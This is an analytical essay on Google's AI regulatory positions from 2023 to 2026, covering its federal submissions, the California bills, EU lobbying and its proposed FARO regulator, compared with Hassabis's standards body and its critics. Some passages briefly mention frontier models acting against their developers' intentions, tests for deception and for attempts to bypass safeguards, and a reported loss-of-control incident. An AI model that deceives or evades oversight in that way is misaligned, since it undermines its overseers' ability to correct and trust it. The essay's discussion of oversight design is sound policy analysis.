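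These tests would support an international system that Google calls "home government" testing, with the slogan "test once, run everywhere". A developer would work with its own government on a narrow set of security assessments. Other countries would then accept the result and let the model into their markets without further government tests, an arrangement known as regulatory reciprocity.

The system would save effort and limit the number of people who handle dangerous information. But Google proposed only voluntary evaluations in the United States and did not say what should happen if a model did badly. Britain or France would therefore be giving up its own check for an American one that the developer could decline and that might not stop a release. Foreign governments may care about different harms, too. European law also covers discrimination, for example, and they would learn little about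 that from an assessment limited to national security.

### Platformer's criticism

Platformer criticized Google's submission for using the word "safety" only once, and accused the company of trying to escape liability if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

The count is right, and the single use of "safety" is in the request for "safety benchmarks". But the count is a misleading measure of Google's concern, because Google discusses severe risks as security issues, much as Platformer said Anthropic did. Google addresses people who misuse AI but not systems that act against their developers' intentions, and it drops the Agenda's concern with bias.

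The complaint about liability is stronger. Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", with no exception for catastrophic harm. It argued that whoever has the most control over a step in a system's life should bear the responsibility, and any liability, for that step, and that a developer often cannot see how another company uses its model. Platformer described the reasoning slightly differently, saying Google would not have known what the user was planning.

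That principle doesn't support a blanket exemption. Suppose a hospital software firm builds a product on a Google model and removes a warning that Google had told it to keep. The firm controlled that step, so it is fair to hold it responsible for the result. Now suppose someone uses Gemini, on Google's own servers, to plan the release of a pathogen, and the model helps because Google's safeguards were poor. The user is the main culprit, but Google chose the safeguards and could monitor the service, so by its own rule it should carry some responsibility for those steps. A law could require the developer to take reasonable precautions without making it answer for everything users do.

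### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its plan on 23 July. The table compares Google's requests with the plan's text in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| Subject | Google's request | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Faster permits, more transmission, help with investment risk | Faster permits, federal land for data centres, a stronger grid |
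| Chip exports | Lighter burdens on cloud firms, better-resourced enforcement | Stricter enforcement, new controls on chipmaking parts, AI exports to allies |
| State laws | Pre-emption for frontier models | Less federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules |
| Copyright | Exceptions for training | No recommendation |
| Liability | No developer responsibility for users' misuse | Review of federal consumer-protection cases that burden AI |
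| Severe risks | Government evaluations, common standards | Government evaluations, compulsory screening in biology |
| Foreign rules | American pressure against restrictions | American advocacy for lighter international rules |

The plan matched Google's positions most closely on energy, government use of AI and evaluations for security risks. It also identified slow adoption as the bottleneck to AI's benefits, a view Google had promoted since 2023. But it offered Google less on the legal questions where the company had most to gain. It did not propose pre-empting state laws and said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" ones. The plan went further than Google had asked on biological risk. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead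 of relying on promises.

The agreement is poor evidence that Google influenced the plan, because other organizations also said the plan matched their proposals. In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of endorsements, Anthropic says many of the recommendations reflect its submission, and a wholesalers' association says several reflect its own. Google had also written its proposals to fit priorities that Trump and Vance had already announced, so the administration probably influenced Google to some extent.

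### Two California bills

Google had opposed a state bill on frontier models before it asked for pre-emption. In 2024 SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers test whether their most powerful models could enable mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or attacks on infrastructure. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million or exceeded a high threshold of computing power. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as CalMatters reported in *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, published by LAist.

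Seven months later, Google asked the federal government to evaluate largely the same dangers. The disagreement was about who should test for them and whether the law should require testing. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, attributed the resistance to the bill's liability provisions, because technology companies were not used to being held to the standards that apply to other products. The bill would also have created a public computing cloud, similar to the shared research resource Google had requested in the Agenda.

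Opponents feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, which would hurt the start-ups that build on them. Wiener answered that technology companies had also predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that it never came. His example weakens the most dramatic forecasts, but a law can burden companies without driving them away. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

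A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) presented as a way to build public trust while innovation continued. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explained that the bill would mostly require a few large companies to publish safety policies and model cards, which they already shared "albeit inconsistently", and to follow those policies. That inconsistency is a good reason for a law, since companies can ignore a voluntary norm.

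Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta gave it what the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, called "soft support". According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, and others wanted amendments. Google's position is less clear. In its March submission, the company endorsed the kind of documents that SB 53 requires but also asked the federal government to override state laws of this type.

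### Europe

In the European Union, Google faced an existing law, the AI Act, which places duties on providers of general-purpose models. While negotiators were still settling the text, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates business lobbying, argued that technology companies had called for regulation in public and resisted it in private. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, he reported that 66% of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–22. The share was 86% for senior European Commission officials. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day.

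These figures show who had access, but not what those people said or what it changed. They also cover the whole industry, and the final Act did regulate general-purpose models. More specifically, Vranken calls risk-based regulation a talking point for keeping rules away from model development. That matches Google's position in 2023 and 2025, when it wanted rules to address applications.

On 30 July 2025, days before the duties took effect, Google announced that it would sign the code of practice, a voluntary document that helps providers comply with them. Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) reported that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had also agreed to sign, while Meta had refused. Google had asked for "proportionate" application of the Act in its EU edition, and it now asked for the same under the code. *We will sign the EU AI Code of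 Practice* welcomed improvements to the draft but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals or the exposure of trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness.

Google's economic reason was that AI could raise Europe's GDP by 8%, or €1.4 trillion a year, by 2034, the top of the range in a study it had commissioned from Implement Consulting Group. That figure is the total gain from generative AI. The cost of the code is only the part of that gain it delays or prevents, which Google did not estimate. If the €1.4 trillion built up evenly over ten years, a one-month delay in adoption across the whole economy would leave annual output roughly €12 billion lower while the gains were building up (1,400 ÷ 120 ≈ 12). That is a large sum, but less than 1% of the total gain. Even this estimate assumes that a slower release by one developer would delay every European firm, when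 many could use a rival's model or an older one.

Walker made the wider case in a speech in Brussels that autumn, calling for regulation that was "focused, aligned and balanced" and that would "oversee outputs, not inputs", so that regulators would address the effects of AI and leave the science alone. This is sensible for most uses, because a regulator can see a biased hiring decision and correct it. It works badly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first bad output may lead to disaster before a regulator can act.

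Much of Walker's evidence concerned regulation in general. He cited a Danish government estimate that new EU rules could cost businesses and public bodies €124 billion a year, and an International Monetary Fund study of trade barriers between member states. Neither measures the cost of the AI Act. He also compared the "up to 83%" of Chinese companies said to use generative AI with about 14% adoption in Europe, but the two numbers come from different sources and may not measure the same thing. Google's competitive argument also changed with the audience. Google had told the US government that policy should preserve America's lead, while Walker told Europeans that Google wanted Europe to help lead. The US and Europe can both gain from adopting AI, but Google cannot promise each an advantage over the other.

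Google's submission argues that regulation stifles innovation, complains about red tape and appeals to the national interest, all of which are common arguments in the industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from around three AI summits, for arguments used to justify corporate influence over AI rules. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was the most frequent, appearing in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest were also among the most common.

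The study depends heavily on judgement. The two people reading each article identified exactly the same methods of influence in only 21 of the 100 articles before they discussed their differences. Some of the articles came from a collection chosen because it dealt with such influence. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much influence companies have. How often an argument appears also does not show whether it is false. Some rules do stifle innovation, and Google would need to show which ones and by how much.

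## Google's 2026 proposal for a frontier AI regulator and its critics

In June 2026, fifteen months after telling the White House that policymakers had paid too much attention to risk, Google proposed a regulator for frontier models in a 21-page paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Google rejects what it calls a "false choice" between over-regulation and no regulation. It wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight to regulate frontier models. For the AI that most people use, it wants to rely on existing law with some additions. Google also argues for AI's opportunities more strongly than before, writing that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out on AI's life-changing benefits". It gives no estimate of the benefits or the dangers to support that claim.

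By then the Trump administration had begun to intervene in the release of new models. In early June, an executive order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The same month, the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies that might receive such an order have good reason to prefer a regulator with written rules.

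Walker gave a different reason when the legal scholar Kevin Frazier interviewed him for Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026). He said that Americans were the least optimistic about AI in a survey of more than sixty countries, and that people who lack optimism don't adopt new tools. He argued that standards and tests they could trust would help the country benefit from AI. Google had linked adoption to trust in 2023, and it now treated oversight as one way to earn that trust.

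### How FARO would work

Google calls the proposed body a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. One model for it is FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Another is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid. Industry pays for both, and a federal agency oversees each. Google also cites the American Medical Association, a weaker comparison because doctors can practise without joining it.

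A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, that could mean any model whose training took 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Google considers this threshold a stopgap because the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. NIST or FARO would soon replace the threshold with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

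Industry funding would let FARO pay market salaries to technical experts, who could hold security clearances. FARO's board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not specify the proportions. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee FARO.

Each developer would first publish a safety framework that sets risk thresholds and describes how the company will respond when a model reaches them. The framework would also cover security, emergency plans and internal oversight. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Independent auditors would use a predefined set of documents to check the company's compliance with the framework once a year. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before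 the auditors finished their report, which would go to FARO in confidence.

These early audits would be procedural: they would check whether a company had kept its own promises, so each company would in effect write the rules for its own audit. If a company promised to test whether each model could help someone make pathogens, and to withhold any model that scored above 80, an auditor would check that the company ran the test and obeyed the limit, but not whether the test was too easy or the limit too high. Google says that substantive audits, which would examine the models themselves, could become compulsory once FARO had adopted technical standards.

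It is unclear how much of the scheme would be compulsory at the start. Google compares FARO to bodies with binding rules and wants it to "enforce" measures of safety, but names no penalties and does not say whether FARO could block a release. Google's May 2023 white paper, by contrast, included penalties. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as "voluntary".

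Google hopes other governments will automatically accept models FARO has verified. In 2025 it asked for similar reciprocity, but with the developer's home government doing the testing. Under the new plan, companies would still give American security agencies early access to some models, but an industry-funded body would grant the approval that other countries accepted. Until substantive audits began, those countries would rely largely on a company's word that it had followed its own framework.

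### Hassabis's plan

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a related proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He also takes FINRA as the model and expects industry to provide most of the money. His Standards Body would have more power than FARO.

| Subject | Google's FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | 10^26 operations at first, then a capability test | Models that meet regularly updated benchmarks |
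| Before release | Company attests that it followed its framework | Review of the model for up to 30 days, voluntary at first |
| Later stage | Substantive audits could become compulsory | Models must pass before entering the US market |
| Dangers tested | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber, biological and other high-risk abilities, plus deception and attempts to bypass safeguards |
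| Board | Independent and industry members, balance unspecified | Majority independent, with industry, government and open-source members |
| Slowing development | Not proposed | Could coordinate a slowdown among leading labs |

The power to coordinate a slowdown is relevant to Google's ranking of risks. Hassabis expects AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed, so he is no less hopeful than Google's policy staff. But he writes that progress is outpacing scientists' understanding and that the field is not giving itself enough time to address the dangers. If he is right, some delay may be necessary to get the benefits at all.

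Hassabis also covers models that act against their developers' intentions, which FARO's capability test leaves out. Frazier pressed Walker on this after an incident, which Frazier described as a loss of control, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Walker answered that FARO would complement classified government testing, and that the goal was to build models safely enough that nobody needed an emergency switch. He did not explain how FARO would check whether a developer had done so.

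Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis's rivals praised his plan, among them OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who called it "excellent". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a stronger regulator, a government agency that could block unsafe models the way aviation authorities can ground aircraft.

### Rules for everyday AI

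Google wants the government to apply existing laws to chatbots and other AI below the frontier, and to amend those laws where necessary. It argues that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. It asks regulators to address outputs rather than inputs, as Walker had in Brussels the previous year.

Google does accept some new duties. Chatbots would have to remind children regularly that they are not talking to a person, filter out sexual and romantic content, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. Companies could not use unpredictable rewards or game-like features to keep children engaged. If a user raised suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause and show crisis resources. Several of these rules govern product design, so Google is willing to accept regulation of more than outputs when the danger is familiar enough.

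Google also wants Congress to require watermarks and tamper-resistant records of origin for AI-generated media. It asks lawmakers to distinguish deceptive content from routine edits such as removing red eyes, because people would soon ignore labels that appeared on everything. Google owns SynthID, one of the watermarks it recommends, so it could comply more easily than a competitor that had to adopt one.

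In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gregory Gondwe (2026), who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, argues that existing law will miss much of the harm from everyday AI. One example is a local newsroom that loses readers and advertising because search engines and chatbots summarise its reporting, without any of them clearly copying an article. In a workplace, software may rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision may look minor, but together they change who holds power. The law usually requires a particular act, an injured person and someone responsible, all of which can be hard to identify in these cases.

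Google concedes part of this, saying that AI raises new questions about how to assign responsibility and that it supports meaningful human oversight of critical employment decisions. But human oversight helps rejected applicants only if they can find out that software was involved and appeal. Gondwe is right to ask who can challenge automated decisions, and Congress could create a right to challenge them without setting up a new agency. The newsroom's problem is harder because readers benefit from getting the news in a summary. Google has an interest in how lawmakers settle that problem because it runs the largest search engine.

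### Electricity, jobs and copyright

Google repeats its 2023 requests for infrastructure, worker training and access to copyrighted works in the 2026 paper. It wants an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the electricity grid, named after the president who began building America's interstate motorways. It asks for faster permits and new transmission lines, and says that data centres can lower household bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs.

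A new data centre can lower or raise what other customers pay for the grid, depending on what it costs to serve. If a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. A data centre that buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours without needing new lines cuts this to 8 cents. If it needs new equipment costing $50 million a year, and all customers share the bill, the figure rises to 12 cents.

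Gondwe objects that Google presents the infrastructure its business needs as a national project, while the burdens on land, water and electricity fall on particular towns. He asks who will measure those burdens and hold companies to their promises. Google says data centres should pay for their own energy and infrastructure, and it supports writing the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which commits companies to this, into federal law. A law would address much of the worry about electricity bills, because regulators could enforce it. It would do less for a town worried about its water, because Google's target of replenishing more water than it consumes by 2030 is voluntary.

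On jobs, Google asks for better data, more apprenticeships and public money for training that employers run. It says the government may need to strengthen unemployment insurance if evidence shows that AI is raising unemployment. That could include benefits that workers keep when they change jobs and wage insurance, which partly makes up for lower pay in a new job. This restores some of the help for displaced workers that Google left out of its 2025 submission, though only as a possibility. As in 2023, Google does not suggest that AI companies should pay for it.

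Google still wants fair use to cover training on public web pages, which it compares to an art student walking through a gallery. It also brings back the phrase "choice and control", which was missing from the 2023 Agenda, and says website owners should be able to refuse such use through a machine-readable tag. Google is testing ways to work with sites whose content keeps its AI answers current, and it pays for some non-public material. Gondwe replies that an opt-out favours whoever collects by default, since a freelance journalist or small African publisher may never learn that a developer used their work. Many writers and artists also can't add a tag because they publish on websites they don't control.

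### Regulating too early or too late

Google ends the paper with the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. When a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is difficult. Google concludes that the government should rely on data rather than guesswork.

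That advice does not resolve the dilemma, which arises because the data are missing while control is still easy. A government that waits for evidence of harm risks acting too late. FARO is a better answer because an institution that starts early and revises its standards as models change can correct rules that prove too strict or too lax more easily than a legislature can amend a law, which takes years.

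Google could have applied the same reasoning to unemployment insurance. It wants to wait for evidence of job losses, but by then the first workers to lose their jobs will already need help. Congress could pass stronger benefits now that begin automatically when unemployment reaches a set level, and they would cost almost nothing if the losses never came.

### Who would control the regulator

Gondwe accepts that regulators need technical knowledge, but he objects that the companies FARO regulates would help fund it, supply much of its expertise and sit on its board. He wants a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law and administered by an independent party, and limits on officials moving between FARO and the companies.

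Specialists Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose further structural changes in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank. They respond to Hassabis's plan, but most of their conditions apply equally to FARO. They compare company-funded evaluation to credit-rating agencies taking payment from the issuers whose debt they rated, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To avoid this, they would have only neutral funders pay for writing safety standards, AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, evaluate the models.

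Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either one. Evaluators could examine models that a company uses internally and has not released, while auditors under Google's proposal would start with selected documents. Google defends narrow access and confidential reports as protection for trade secrets and sensitive security findings. Nguyen and colleagues answer the security concern well by proposing to publish general ratings, give detailed findings to the developer, and classify the most dangerous details. Gondwe's proposed public audit summaries would work in much the same way.

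They are closer to Google than to Hassabis on what a regulator should do first. They say the science of measuring frontier models is too immature for much confidence in a single test of a single model, so a regulator should begin by certifying processes and continuous monitoring. This supports starting with procedural audits and is a reason for caution about Hassabis's timetable, in which the body would be operating by the end of 2026 and a compulsory test might follow quickly.

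When Frazier raised the suspicion that large companies wanted a regulator to keep competitors out, Walker said FARO should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives. He mainly argued that standards would fall behind the technology without people working on the most advanced systems. That is a good reason to hire engineers from industry, but FARO could hire them without giving their former employers board seats.

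In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) worries more about control by the President. Gadinis points to a Supreme Court decision in June that left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Google's three candidates for overseeing FARO are all cabinet departments, and a president could press any of them to delay one company's model or approve another's. Gadinis would prefer an independent board to write standards and outside auditors to check compliance, as in accounting.

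Gondwe also objects to Google's wish for the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". He fears that a regulator that delays a model for lack of evidence will look like a threat to American competitiveness. Walker thinks too much caution would leave the country behind, while too little would lose public trust. Regulators normally weigh such drawbacks, and the SEC has to consider competition when it writes rules. But AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to release models quickly, so FARO would add more by supplying the caution they lack.

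Foreign governments have their own reasons to hesitate. Gondwe notes that an American body focused on frontier security may overlook failures in local languages or dependence on foreign cloud services. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments. Walker said FARO would have deep roots in international standards organisations and that global talks could proceed in parallel. This would give other countries some say in the technical standards, but none in FARO's decisions about particular models.

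### What the White House has done since

Hassabis told Axios that he had briefed the administration on these ideas before publishing his essay and that the response was "very positive". Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that officials were considering an independent regulator with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to Nguyen and colleagues. This contact makes Google's influence more plausible than it was for the 2025 Action Plan, but the government acted first on early access to models, with a June order that Google's paper cites.

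Officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but work on it then stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The administration made more progress with the request for early access, finalising a framework under which companies share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

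In mid-September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September the White House issued another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), alongside an accord with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That preference fits the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan, but not the later stage, which would require a model to pass a test before it enters the market.

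### Changes inside Google

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August to become its chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, Walker's department, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was part of a reorganisation planned for early September. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

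The team could bring technical knowledge to Google's policy work, and the move alone does not show that its judgements have changed. But the fear matters for FARO, because a company's attestation is only as reliable as the employees who look for problems. Those employees may find it harder to report a model's flaws if they answer to the department that argues for lighter rules. A procedural audit would catch this only if the company's framework protected their independence.

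In October, James Manyika said in a Bloomberg interview that AI was too important not to regulate and that any existential risk deserved serious attention. He rejected forecasts of mass unemployment and expected most jobs to change rather than disappear. He also said that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities", as Kanchwala reported in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*. Following this principle would sometimes mean holding back a useful model until its safeguards were ready. Hassabis's plan provides for such delays through a compulsory test and a coordinated slowdown, while Google's FARO paper leaves the decision to the developer.
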